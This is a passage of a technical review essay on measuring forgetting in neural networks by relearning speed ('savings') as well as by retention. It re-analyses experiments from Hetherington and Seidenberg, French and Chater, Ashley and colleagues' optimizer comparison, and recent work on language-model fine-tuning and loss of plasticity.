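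Shuffling may exaggerate the effect. If a trace of the old link between 44 and "book" remains, it could make that pair easier to relearn and also make 44 and "chair" harder to learn, so the comparison would count the trace twice. The difference would still be evidence of a trace, because neither effect could occur without one.

Colin MacLeod made the same comparison between old and new pairings in 1988, in experiments on savings for pictures and words. Looking back on this work in *The Six R's of Remembering* (2013), he describes savings as a residue in memory that speeds relearning even when a person has no conscious memory of the original learning. Some theories of memory also separate recall from relearning speed. They give each item a retrieval strength, which alone determines whether a person can recall it now, and a storage strength, which makes relearning faster.

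The shuffled pairs are an early example of the "comparable new task" baseline, and Zhou's experiment on language models applies the same principle to made-up facts. The first researchers to measure savings in a neural network also used this kind of baseline, but a less closely matched one.

### The arithmetic network

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported that a network that had learned to add 1 to other numbers lost the ability when they taught it to add 2. Its accuracy on the first set of problems fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the second set, and to 30% after two passes. People forget gradually in comparable experiments, so the result cast doubt on such networks as models of human memory.

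Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network, which had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. A separate block of 12 input units represented each of the two digits, with three neighbouring units switched on, and the other four input units indicated the operation. Digits that differ by one share two of their three active units, so the inputs for 1+5 and 2+5 are almost identical. Because they require different answers, learning one is likely to disturb the other.

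They trained the network on 16 ones problems for 40 epochs, or passes through the whole set, and then on 16 twos problems for another 40. An answer counted as correct if the output was closer to the right answer than to any other. Averaged over five runs, the number of correct answers on the ones problems fell from 16 to 8.6 after one epoch on the twos, and to 2.8 after five. Results were similar with 13, 25 or 50 hidden units.

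Measured by retention, the network had nearly forgotten the ones. To test whether the weights still held anything useful about them, Hetherington and Seidenberg continued training on a mixed set of 15 ones and 15 threes. If training on the twos had completely erased the ones, the network should learn them no faster than the threes, which were supposed to be new. They ran the experiment ten times, retraining for 40 epochs each time.

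At the start of retraining, the network got 12.5% of the ones right. It got 86.3% right after three epochs and 97.5% after five. Its average error on them fell from 1.73 to 0.11 in those five epochs, whereas during first learning it was still 0.144 after 15 epochs.

Hetherington and Seidenberg present this recovery as an effect of savings, but their own comparison does not support that reading. Over the same five epochs the network performed similarly on the threes. A rise that also occurs on problems the network had hardly seen cannot be evidence of memory for the ones. Eighty epochs of addition had probably prepared the network to learn any further addition problem quickly, and comparing the ones only with their own first learning would have mistaken this preparation for memory. (Each retraining epoch also contained 30 problems instead of 16, so epochs in the two phases are not equal amounts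 of training.)

The evidence for savings appears over the first 25 epochs as a whole, when the network made larger errors on the threes than on the ones. F(1,18) was 43.42 for the size of the error and 46.77 for the number of correct answers. F compares the variation between the two sets with the variation among runs, and values this high would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments if the sets did not really differ. If the ones and threes were level after five epochs, with the ones already at 97.5%, then what the network retained of the ones mainly helped it finish relearning them and contributed little to the fast early recovery.

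Unequal difficulty is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the ones and the threes. In a control simulation, new networks learned the mixed set from random weights, and ones and threes did not differ significantly in error or accuracy. This doesn't rule out unequal difficulty, because the networks in the main experiment had just spent 40 epochs on the twos, which might have made the threes harder to learn than the ones for reasons unrelated to memory. The coding of the digits gives no obvious reason to expect this, as 1 and 3 each share two units with 2. A matched network trained on the twos but never on the ones would have resolved the question.

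### The trouble with joint training

Training on both sets at once had the advantage that the ones and threes started from the same weights and had the same learning rate. But the two sets also shared those weights throughout retraining, so each step on a ones problem also changed the network's answers to the threes.

This could have biased the result in either direction. Any remaining knowledge of the ones might have helped the network learn the threes, which involve the same operation and many of the same digits. The threes would then have improved faster than they would have alone, and the experiment would understate savings. But once the network had relearned the ones, it had to learn the threes without disrupting them, so some of the threes' delay might come from competition during retraining.

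The problem sets add a small bias. By Hetherington and Seidenberg's description, the threes included 3+1 and 3+2, which the network had already practised among the ones and twos. So two of the 15 problems in the comparison set were not new, which would tend to make savings look smaller.

Saving the weights after training on the twos, then retraining one copy on the ones and another on the threes, would have prevented the sets from affecting each other. This design would still have needed the control network that never learned the ones.

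In a second example from the same paper, a network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable English words then had 20 training trials on "pint" alone, which made its pronunciation of "tint" worse. Two trials on "tint" brought the error below its original level. The recovery was fast, but the example includes no comparison to show how much two trials would have improved a word that the network had never learned.

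### Using savings to prevent forgetting

Hetherington and Seidenberg drew a practical conclusion from savings: if a little retraining restores old problems, a learner that meets them now and then should not lose them. Children do not learn all the ones, then all the twos, without ever going back. In a third simulation the experimenters therefore phased old problems out gradually. Each set had 13 problems, and some sets appeared twice in every epoch:

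| Stage (10 epochs each at first) | Ones | Twos | Threes | Fours | Fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each new set caused a small drop in performance on the ones, followed by a quick recovery, and the drop was smaller by stage 4. The experimenters then extended the last stage. After 35 epochs without any ones, and 2,730 trials on other problems, the network still got 11.8 of the 13 ones right, or 91%. In the original blocked training, just 80 trials on the twos had reduced its score on the ones to 2.8 out of 16.

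Retention improved greatly, but this does not show that savings caused the gain, because the schedule changed several things together. The network practised each ones problem 60 times in all, compared with 40 in the blocked version. It also learned the ones alongside the twos, threes and fours, so training could find weights that suited all of them. Replaying old examples would protect the ones in this way even if a network that had lost them relearned them no faster than new problems. Hetherington and Seidenberg warned that their simulations covered only a few of the very many possible networks and training schedules.

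### Two measures in the 1990s

Researchers in the following decade measured both retention and savings. Many measured retention by exact recognition. After the new training, they presented each old input and checked whether every output unit was still on the right side of a threshold, typically within 0.5 of its target. A failure meant that the network could no longer produce the old answer. When they measured savings, they took quick relearning to mean that the forgetting was shallow, with the weights still close enough to a solution for training to reach it quickly.

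For a time, savings was the main measure of forgetting in some of this work. French notes in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a report on a 1993 workshop, that all the speakers used it. One speaker, Hetherington, had found that first training a network on many items of the same kind nearly eliminated the interference. After this training, new items produced more distinct patterns in the hidden units and so interfered less with each other. French reported a similar benefit from making hidden patterns more distinct by leaving only a few units highly active, but this method failed on large sets because too few distinct patterns were available.

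By the end of the decade, researchers had also found cases of catastrophic forgetting in which models no longer produced the old material and were slow to relearn it. Reporting both retention and relearning speed became common.

French and Chater (2002), in *Using Noise to Compute Error Surfaces in Connectionist Networks*, describe a method that protects old learning without storing old examples. It feeds random inputs through the trained network to estimate how steeply the old error would rise in each direction of weight change, then penalizes moves in the steep directions during new training. In their first test, which used two sets of four patterns designed to clash, the method improved both retention and relearning speed. Average error on the old set was 0.38 instead of 0.80, the network got 67.5% of the old patterns right instead of 10.25%, and it relearned them in 42% fewer epochs.

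In the second test, the network learned the voting records of 20 members of the US Congress one at a time, with the member's party as the answer. This time the protected network's average error was only 0.05 lower than the ordinary network's, but it relearned a record in 16.9 epochs on average, compared with 30.8 for the ordinary network, or about 45% fewer. French and Chater tested each record separately and restored the saved weights before the next, so relearning one record could not affect the results for another.

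They took the faster relearning to mean that the method made forgetting shallower. But some of the difference comes from the mastery criterion, under which the network knew a record if its error was below 0.2. The median error was at or below that level for all 20 records with the new method, but for only 9 with ordinary training. A record with an error of 0.19 needs no relearning, while one at 0.21 needs some, so a small improvement in retention near the criterion can produce a much larger one in average relearning time.

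## The comparison of four optimizers by Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton

French and Chater's method improved both retention and relearning speed, so either measure would have led to the same conclusion. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton found that the best optimizer can depend on the measure in *Does Standard Backpropagation Forget Less Catastrophically Than Adam?* (2021), a retitled version of their paper on Adam. They trained the same small network with four optimizers. RMSProp had the best retention, but plain SGD had the best relearning score. Much of this conflict comes from how they calculated the relearning score.

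### The experiment

Both tasks used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Task A was to tell ones from twos, and task B was to tell threes from fours. Each network trained in four phases, on A, B, A and B, and moved to the next phase when it met the criterion of 90% running accuracy for five steps. Each step used a single image, and no image appeared twice in a run.

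The network had one hidden layer of 100 units and four output units, one per digit. It received no task label, so its output always covered all four digits even though only two could be right.

The four optimizers were SGD, SGD with momentum, RMSProp and Adam. RMSProp divides SGD's step αg, where α is the step size and g the slope, by the square root of a running average of g². This makes the steps more similar in size between weights with steep slopes and weights with shallow ones. Adam roughly combines RMSProp with momentum, and corrects its running averages for having started at zero.

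For each optimizer, the researchers tried 16 step sizes and kept the one that got through all four phases in the fewest steps, averaged over 50 runs. They then did 500 new runs with that step size, varying the initial weights and the order of the images. They repeated the procedure on Fashion MNIST, which has the same format but shows clothes instead of digits.

The phase lengths below are averages over the 500 runs. The retention scores come from Ashley's (2020) master's thesis, *Understanding Forgetting in Artificial Neural Networks*, which reports the same MNIST phase lengths. The last column is the average T1 divided by the average T3.

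| MNIST | Retention | First phase (T1) | Third phase (T3) | T1 / T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2.0% | 82.98 | 136.14 | 0.61 |
| Momentum | 1.8% | 135.88 | 155.03 | 0.88 |
| RMSProp | 26.4% | 60.19 | 49.29 | 1.22 |
| SGD | 7.7% | 105.67 | 52.12 | 2.03 |

RMSProp kept more than three times as much accuracy as SGD. By the ratio, though, SGD is well ahead.

| Fashion MNIST | First phase (T1) | Third phase (T3) | T1 / T3 |
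|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 59.89 | 153.16 | 0.39 |
| Momentum | 107.46 | 205.26 | 0.52 |
| RMSProp | 36.39 | 80.90 | 0.45 |
| SGD | 58.21 | 75.86 | 0.77 |

The second table has no retention column because retention was almost zero with every optimizer. Because of this floor effect, retention cannot be used to rank the four optimizers. One likely reason is that the networks had much more time to forget the first task during phase 2. The second clothing task took between 375 and 816 steps to master, roughly four to five times as long as the second digit task. Relearning times still differed widely, and they are the experiment's only evidence about which optimizer forgets less on this dataset.

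Every ratio for Fashion MNIST is below 1, which means that all four optimizers took longer to relearn task A than to learn it from random weights. The savings are −0.30 for SGD and −1.56 for Adam. The networks can still have kept something useful from phase 1, because relearning is also slowed by a bias they acquire in phase 2. After phase 1 on MNIST, their accuracy on threes and fours was 0%, although guessing among four digits would give 25%, so they had learned never to answer "three" or "four". Phase 2 reverses this, and a network starts phase 3 with a strong bias against the right answers, which a network with random weights doesn't have to unlearn. A matched network trained only on B would show how much was kept from phase 1, but the experiment doesn't include one.

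### Why the MNIST conflict depends on the ratio

RMSProp and SGD relearn the digits in about the same number of steps. RMSProp needs 49.29 ± 1.1 steps and SGD needs 52.12 ± 1.5. SGD gets the higher ratio because it took 106 steps to learn the task the first time, while RMSProp took 60.

Ranking the four optimizers by T3, the length of the third phase, gives the order RMSProp, SGD, Adam, momentum. Retention gives the same order, although Adam and momentum are too close to separate. Someone who recorded only T3 would have reported that retention and relearning agree.

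The ratio also has a different ceiling for each learner. Each phase lasts at least five steps, so a network that forgot nothing would score about T1/5, which is 21 for SGD and 12 for RMSProp. RMSProp would therefore score lower than SGD even if neither network forgot anything.

On Fashion MNIST, the choice between T3 and the ratio affects a different pair, Momentum and RMSProp. Momentum ranks second by the ratio and last by T3. It needs two and a half times as many steps as RMSProp to relearn the task, but it took three times as long to learn it the first time, so it ranks ahead of RMSProp by the ratio.

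If T1 is a fair baseline, the ratio still shows a real difference in how much of the first phase's learning remained. On MNIST, SGD needed about half as much training to relearn the task as to learn it the first time, and RMSProp needed more than four-fifths as much.

The comparison may be unfair, particularly to RMSProp. In its usual form, RMSProp lacks Adam's bias correction, so its running average of g² starts near zero and the early steps are very large. With the averaging coefficient of 0.999 used here, and slopes of constant size, the first step is about 32 times α. The multiple falls to about 4 after 60 steps, when phase 1 typically ends, and to 2.6 after 160 steps, when phase 3 typically begins. These figures are rough because real slopes vary, but they suggest that RMSProp took larger steps when it first learned task A than it could when relearning it. That would shorten T1 and lower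 the ratio for reasons unrelated to memory.

### Averaging the ratios

The ratios in the tables are ratios of averages. Ashley instead calculated a ratio for each run and averaged those, which gives noticeably higher numbers:

| MNIST | Ratio of averages | Average of ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Momentum | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| RMSProp | 1.22 | 1.80 |
| SGD | 2.03 | 3.43 |

The optimizers rank in the same order under both methods, but momentum relearns more slowly than it learned under the first method and faster under the second.

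The gap comes from runs with a very short third phase, whose high ratios dominate the average. A researcher who wants the expected relearning time should use the ratio of averages or report both phase lengths. Readers can recalculate the scores only because Ashley and colleagues report both lengths in an appendix.

### Retention and relearning time within one optimizer

The conflict between RMSProp and SGD may not show that the two measures differ much if it disappears when T3 replaces the ratio. The best evidence that they differ comes from a less prominent part of the study, in which the researchers varied only RMSProp's averaging coefficient. A higher coefficient makes the running average reach further back.

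| RMSProp coefficient | Retention | T1 | T3 | T1 / T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 3.4% | 70.15 | 62.59 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 6.9% | 70.49 | 47.98 | 1.47 |
| 0.99 | 22.6% | 61.37 | 43.89 | 1.40 |
| 0.999 | 26.4% | 60.19 | 49.29 | 1.22 |

Between 0.9 and 0.999, retention almost quadruples, from 7% to 26% accuracy at the start of phase 3, but the two networks take about 48 and 49 steps to relearn to the criterion. These are absolute step counts from the same optimizer, so the comparison doesn't depend on a choice of baseline.

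This is more striking because the mastery criterion probably makes the two measures more likely to agree. The thesis defines running accuracy as an average of the network's answers during the phase. If that average goes back to the start of the phase, each wrong answer takes nine right ones to offset, and a phase of 50 steps can contain at most five errors. A network with worse retention should make more errors in its first few steps, and each one should lengthen the phase. The similar values of T3 suggest that the network with lower retention made up for its worse start by correcting its errors faster.

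The results for momentum are simpler, because both measures show more forgetting as the coefficient rises. As it goes from 0.81 to 0.9 to 0.99, retention falls from 3.8% to 1.8% to 0.3%, and T3 rises from 107 to 155 to 806 steps. But the step size stayed fixed. In the usual form of momentum, a constant gradient g eventually produces updates of αg/(1 − β), where α is the step size and β is the momentum coefficient. So updates at the highest setting are about 19 times as large as at the lowest, and their size, rather than momentum itself, could explain the extra forgetting.

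Retention also improves a lot with a second exposure. After phase 4, when the networks had trained on both tasks twice, accuracy on ones and twos was 78% with RMSProp, 51% with SGD, 20% with Adam and 15% with momentum. Ashley ran an earlier experiment, with SGD alone, for eight phases. Mastering ones and twos took 117, 49, 27 and then 21 steps, and mastering threes and fours took 123, 35, 22 and then 16. An experimenter who stops after the third phase measures only the first and largest of these drops.

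The order of the tasks mattered too. When SGD learned threes and fours first, retention of the first task was 2.9%, compared with 8.1% in the usual order. Swapping two easy tasks changed retention by a factor of nearly three, about as much as the difference between SGD and RMSProp. The average relearning ratio changed much less, from 4.15 to 3.57.

### Activation overlap and pairwise interference

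The study includes two other measures that don't require a mastery criterion or separate phases, so researchers can calculate them while a network is learning a single task.

Activation overlap goes back to an argument by French in 1991 that networks forget because they use the same hidden units for different inputs. For two inputs a and b, and a network with n hidden units, Ashley and colleagues define it as

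(1/n) Σ hᵢ(a) hᵢ(b),

where hᵢ(a) is the activity of hidden unit i when the network receives a. The overlap is high if the same units respond strongly to both inputs.

Pairwise interference measures the harm itself. It is the change in the error on a when the network takes one training step on b:

J(after the step; a) − J(before the step; a).

A positive value means that learning b worsened performance on a. For a small SGD step, the value is approximately −α times the dot product of the two gradients, the same quantity that governs forgetting between whole tasks.

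For each measure, the researchers averaged over pairs drawn from a fixed set of examples. They added two tests from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its actions. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In Acrobot, a double pendulum has to swing itself upward. In both tests, a fixed rule chose the actions while the networks learned to predict how many steps remained. Consecutive examples in these tests are very similar, so interference is a risk even within one task.

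These are the rankings, with 1 the best and an equals sign for ties:

| Measure | Test | Adam | Momentum | RMSProp | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | MNIST | =3 | =3 | 1 | 2 |
| Relearning ratio | MNIST | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Relearning ratio | Fashion MNIST | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Activation overlap | MNIST | 4 | =1 | 3 | =1 |
| Activation overlap | Fashion MNIST | =3 | =1 | =3 | =1 |
| Activation overlap | Mountain Car | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
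| Activation overlap | Acrobot | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Pairwise interference | MNIST | =3 | =3 | 2 | 1 |
| Pairwise interference | Fashion MNIST | =3 | =3 | =1 | =1 |
| Pairwise interference | Mountain Car | =1 | =1 | 3 | 4 |
| Pairwise interference | Acrobot | =3 | 1 | =3 | 2 |

On MNIST, activation overlap puts RMSProp near the bottom and momentum at the top, whereas retention does the reverse. Ashley and colleagues conclude that overlap alone cannot be the cause of catastrophic forgetting, and they advise against using it as the only measure. Another reason for caution is that the formula depends on how strongly the units respond as well as on which ones do. Doubling all the activities quadruples the overlap even though the pattern stays the same.

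Pairwise interference agrees better with the other measures on the two image datasets. Its ranking of the optimizers is less stable elsewhere. For example, SGD ranks best on MNIST and worst on Mountain Car. The ranking also depends on the summary statistic. The paper uses interference at the end of training, which puts RMSProp third on Mountain Car, but RMSProp had the lowest interference of the four optimizers when averaged over all of training.

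### The argument for reporting both measures

Ashley and colleagues argue that retention and relearning are both established measures with roots in psychology, but rank the optimizers differently. A study using only one could therefore reach a conclusion that the other would contradict. They recommend reporting at least one measure of each kind, or pairwise interference where neither is possible. Hetherington and Seidenberg made a similar point in 1989 using a single network, but did not compare learners.

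The recommendation still holds after the recalculation, though for somewhat different reasons from the ones they stress. The main disagreement, between RMSProp and SGD, is weak support because it disappears when relearning is measured in steps. Two other results are better support because, in each, one measure showed something the other did not. On Fashion MNIST, retention hit its floor but relearning did not. In the comparison of RMSProp coefficients, relearning time did not reflect a large difference in retention.

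The recalculation also shows that requiring "a relearning measure" is too vague. T3 and T1/T3 can disagree with each other as much as either disagrees with retention, as momentum's results on Fashion MNIST show. If a report gives retention and the ratio but not the phase lengths, the reader cannot tell a learner that relearns quickly from one that was slow to begin with. Even with both lengths, the reader cannot use T1 to separate memory of the task from a change in general learning speed.

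It is less clear how far the results apply to other networks. The image networks had one hidden layer, and the largest network in the study had two. Each image dataset provided two tasks, which had two classes each and used the same kind of picture.

A more specific limitation is that the two tasks use separate output units. Under the loss the researchers used, the training signal to the "one" and "two" units shrinks during phase 2 as their probabilities fall. Once these are near zero, the weights leading into those units hardly change, which preserves part of the solution to task A while the network learns task B. This could make relearning faster without improving retention, because the network still answers "three" or "four" to everything. Having both tasks share two output units would remove this protection and might change the relationship between retention and relearning speed.

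Another difficulty is that step size had a large effect on both retention and relearning, and the researchers chose it to minimize the total length of all four phases. This favors fast learning and relearning, and favors retention only indirectly. Choosing step sizes for the best retention, or comparing optimizers at the same amount of learning on task B, might change the ranking. The optimizers also spent different amounts of time on B. RMSProp mastered it in 100 steps on average, SGD in 121, Adam in 162 and momentum in 192, which is also the order of their retention scores. The difference in exposure probably explains some of the gap in retention, but not all of it, since RMSProp with a coefficient of 0.81 spent 119 steps on B and retained less than half as much as SGD.

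Each network relearned with the optimizer that had trained it. T3 therefore depends on both what phase 2 left in the weights and how quickly the optimizer learns in general. Saving the weights after phase 2 and retraining all four sets with one common optimizer would separate these effects, and would take very little compute in a network this small.

Ashley and colleagues recommended plain SGD when in doubt and advised against Adam, because SGD finished in the top two in six of the eight comparisons in their main table and Adam in only one. They conjectured that Adam might inherit the weaknesses of both momentum and RMSProp.

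### Optimizers and forgetting in language models

The advice to prefer SGD seems wrong for pretrained language models. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, report that a model forgets least when fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain it. They pretrained two copies of GPT-2 small, one with AdamW (a common variant of Adam) and one with Muon, a newer optimizer that computes each update for a whole weight matrix at once. They then fine-tuned both on mathematics, instruction following and code.

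They measured forgetting by the loss on the original pretraining text, and new learning by the loss on the new task. They tried a range of step sizes for each optimizer and saved checkpoints during training. They then compared how much each optimizer forgot at the same level of new learning. In every case the pretraining optimizer did best. SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot significantly more than the others for the same amount of learning.

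Earlier work had found that LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices without changing the original weights, forgets less than full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues could reproduce that result by using only the step size that learned the new task best. When they also allowed smaller step sizes, full fine-tuning could forget much less while learning only a little less, and for any LoRA checkpoint they found a fully fine-tuned one that learned the new task better and forgot less. Full fine-tuning with AdamW also beat LoRA, Muon and the other optimizers on Llama-2-7B, a much larger model that its developers had pretrained with AdamW.

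Their explanation starts from the quadratic approximation of forgetting. Let x be the inputs that one layer receives when the model processes its old data, and ΔW the change that fine-tuning makes to the layer's weights. Under some simplifying assumptions, forgetting in that layer is proportional to the average of

½ ‖ΔW x‖²,

the squared size of the change in the layer's outputs on old data.

Adam tends to change every weight by a similar amount. If no weight changes by more than δ, no output can change by more than

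δ (|x₁| + |x₂| + …).

The bound is low if most of the inputs are close to zero, and Liu and colleagues found that pretraining with AdamW produces such sparse activity much more than pretraining with Muon does. An Adam-style update therefore suits a model pretrained with Adam. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for a family of optimizers that includes Muon and an idealized Adam, but the proof relies on strong assumptions about network activity, and most of their experiments use small models.

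This contradicts the MNIST results less directly than it might seem to. Ashley and colleagues trained each network from random weights with a single optimizer, so all four optimizers satisfied the consistency rule. Liu and colleagues used SGD only on models that other optimizers had pretrained. When they compared AdamW throughout with Muon throughout, Muon had a clearly better trade-off on instruction following, a slightly better one on code and a slightly worse one on mathematics. It therefore matters which model an optimizer is going to change, as well as how it computes its steps.

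Watts and colleagues changed only the pretraining. They used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which steers the weights toward flatter regions of the loss. SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most steeply, computes the slope there, then returns to the starting point and uses that slope for the actual step. In a model with 60 million weights, later training on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.1 after pretraining with SAM and 0.5 after AdamW, when both models had learned the code equally well.

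Two simpler changes to AdamW also reduced forgetting: a higher peak learning rate during pretraining and a shorter final period of lowering the learning rate. The best trade-off came when this final period was 5% of training, the shortest setting tested, although 20% gave the best model before fine-tuning. For both changes, the settings that gave the best model at the end of pretraining also made it forget more afterward. In the one-billion-weight model, SAM reduced forgetting after training on two mathematics datasets and an instruction-following dataset, but not after training on music.

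Neither of these 2026 papers measures relearning in its main experiments. Both define forgetting as lost performance on old material immediately after the change, shown by higher pretraining loss or lower benchmark scores. Their results are therefore evidence only about retention.

A relearning test would be fairly simple to add. The researchers could retrain each fine-tuned checkpoint on the original text and count the tokens it needs to return to its old loss. The ratio T1/T3 would be useless, since T1 would be all of pretraining, but the token counts could be compared directly. The researchers would also have to choose an optimizer for the retraining. If AdamW suits the models it pretrained, it may also restore them faster, so a fair test would retrain every checkpoint twice, once with its pretraining optimizer and once with an optimizer that is the same for all checkpoints.

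## Long training sequences in which old tasks return

Most of the experiments so far bring an old task back once, at the end. In a longer sequence it can come back many times, and the relearning steps add up. Suppose one learner needs 400 steps to learn a task and 15 to relearn it, while another needs 100 and 80. If the task returns 50 times, the first learner trains for 1,150 steps in total and the second for 4,100. These totals assume that relearning takes the same number of steps at every return. In real sequences that number can fall or rise, and memory is only one of the reasons.

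### Tasks that contradict each other

He, Sygnowski and colleagues (2019), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning via Meta Learning*, argued that researchers should aim for "faster remembering" instead of less forgetting. Their main argument concerns tasks that contradict each other. The right answer y can depend on a hidden context c as well as on the input x:

y = f(x, c).

When the context changes, the same input x needs a different answer. A network that receives only x cannot answer correctly in both contexts, so high retention on every task is impossible. But the network can still use a few recent examples to identify the current task and adapt to it.

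The method uses meta-learning, which trains a model to learn quickly. Before each prediction, the learner takes a few gradient steps on the previous batch and its correct answers. It then uses the remaining error to make slower changes, which carry over from task to task. Three versions of the method differ in what the quick steps adjust: all the weights, a mask that scales the weights, or a few coefficients that combine stored components. To protect the slow changes from forgetting, the learner keeps an uncertainty estimate σ for each weight and makes its steps proportional to σ². Weights that earlier tasks depend on have a low σ, so they move less.

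He and colleagues trained several learners on five MNIST tasks in a row, all with the same images but each with the digit labels shuffled differently. After the last task, they tested each learner on every task, first letting it take five gradient steps on a batch of 128 examples from that task. Adam and the uncertainty-based optimizer without meta-learning scored at chance level on all but the last task, but the meta-learners recalled the earlier ones. When the five tasks were replayed for ten iterations each, the meta-learners returned to almost perfect accuracy one iteration after each switch, while the other two learners started again from scratch. An experiment with ten sine curves gave a similar result.

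A third experiment used ten alphabets of handwritten characters, where each image shows which task it belongs to. With one output layer for all the alphabets, the meta-learners did about as well as the uncertainty-based optimizer did with a separate output layer for each. With a single output layer, that optimizer scored zero on every alphabet except the last.

These experiments show that the networks adapt quickly, but not necessarily that they remember. A batch of 128 labelled digits contains enough information to work out a shuffle the network has never seen, and meta-learning trains this skill. None of the three experiments includes an unseen task for comparison. The comparison with Adam is also uneven, because He and colleagues tuned the other methods but left Adam at its default settings. The default step size moves each weight by only about 0.001 per step, so five steps could change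 the network little, even if its weights had retained much of the old task.

### Retraining that gets cheaper

Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, trained an ordinary image network with no protection against forgetting on ten tasks that did not conflict. Each task was a yes-or-no question about a picture, such as "is there a red object?", and the network received the question as part of its input. Training had ten episodes, each of which added one question. Half the examples in an episode were for the new question, and the old questions shared the other half equally. An episode ended when the network reached 95% accuracy on new images for every question so far. They ran the full sequence 180 times with the tasks in different orders.

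Learning each new task lowered performance on the old ones, but less each time. The number of examples needed to bring an old task back to 95% fell roughly as a power law, shrinking by about the same factor with every doubling of the number of times the network had trained on that task. By the last few episodes, performance on the first task hardly dropped.

The exception was the first task in the second episode, which took more examples to relearn than to learn initially. An experimenter who stopped after two tasks, as many do, would have found negative savings and missed the improvement that followed. This early interference almost disappeared when the first two questions were about different properties, such as colour and shape.

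Some of the fall in retraining may arise because Davidson and Mozer counted only examples of the task itself. In episode 2, the old task gets half of all the training, but in episode 10 each old task gets an eighteenth. If an old task needs a ninth as many of its own examples in episode 10 as in episode 2, the total amount of training is therefore the same, and in episode 10 nearly all of it is on related tasks that may help. Other mixes of old and new examples gave similar results, but the total amount of training would be a better measure of the computation required.

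Their test of forgetting avoids this problem. They copied the weights at the start of each episode, trained the copy on the new task alone and tracked its accuracy on the old tasks. Since guessing gets half the answers right, they wrote accuracy as

a = 0.5 + 0.5m,

where m is the strength of the memory, and fitted the decline with m = αe^(−βt), where t counts batches of 1,500 examples. The decay rate β fell with each further round of practice. So in this network retention and relearning speed improved together.

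New tasks also became easier to learn from the third one onward. When tasks had been practiced for the same number of rounds, the network relearned those from late in the sequence with less training than early ones. Part of the saving therefore came from a general improvement at interpreting these images.

### Relearning that gets slower

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Rainbow, a strong game-playing system, on a repeating cycle of Atari games without ever resetting its weights. Each visit to a game lasted 20 million frames, so in a cycle of ten games, 180 million frames passed before a game returned. In most games the agent learned more slowly at every return and ended with a lower score. In some it eventually stopped improving.

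Abbas and colleagues compared Rainbow with a hypothetical agent that forgets everything between visits to a game but always learns like a new agent. They took this baseline's scores from Rainbow's first visit to each game. Rainbow eventually scored below the baseline, so forgetting alone cannot explain its decline. The results average just five runs because some experiments took 50 days. The researchers claim only that such failures can happen.

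In the game Alien, Rainbow's weights changed only 20% as much during the tenth visit as during the first, compared with 75% for an agent that played only Alien for the same number of frames. Rainbow's errors were large, but its gradients had shrunk almost to nothing. Its hidden units used the ReLU function, which outputs zero for any negative input, and a unit that outputs zero passes no gradient to its incoming weights. In the final part of the network, fewer than 1% of the units were still active.

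Replacing ReLU with CReLU, which outputs the positive parts of both x and −x, keeps one of the two outputs active for almost any input. With this change, the agent relearned much faster, matching or beating the reset baseline at every return in a five-game cycle. But it still had to learn each game again, and Abbas and colleagues saw no sign that it had retained anything from earlier visits.

When the agent cycled through variants of a single game, it clearly lost plasticity in Breakout, but in Freeway it recovered faster each time it returned to a variant and beat its earlier scores.

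In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied plasticity separately from memory. They trained networks on a long series of new, equally difficult tasks, each of which was to tell two types of object apart in photographs. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little or no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Dohare (2023) reports a fall in accuracy from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*.

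Another experiment added image classes five at a time while continuing to train the network on all the old ones. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 it was 5% less accurate.

Adam made the loss of plasticity worse, whereas penalties that keep the weights small often reduced it. Dohare and colleagues got the best results by resetting a tiny fraction of little-used units at each step, which seemed to maintain plasticity indefinitely. This might be a disadvantage when old tasks return, since units that the current task hardly uses may hold what remains of an earlier task.

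Language models can lose plasticity too, but the measured effects are small. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding token embeddings, on eight languages in rotation, switching languages every 5 billion tokens. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, recorded how quickly the copy's loss fell, and then discarded the copy.

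At first, training on the other languages usually made Vietnamese easier to learn. In the largest model, the average loss while learning it fell by more than 1.5%. Later the trend reversed. The reversal came right after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh in one with 83 million weights. The researchers estimate that it begins after

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, three times larger than any they trained, this gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so the cause cannot just be abrupt switching.

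### Separating memory from general learning speed

With a comparable new task as the baseline, an evaluator can split the change in cost into a general part and a part specific to the old task. Let T_first be the cost of learning the old task originally, T_old the cost of relearning it, and T_new the cost of learning the new task at the same point in the sequence. Then

T_first − T_old = (T_first − T_new) + (T_new − T_old).

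The first bracket is the change in general learning speed. The second is the advantage of the old task over one the network has never seen. Two invented cases show how much the total can hide:

| T_first | T_new | T_old | Total saving | General learning speed | Specific to the old task |
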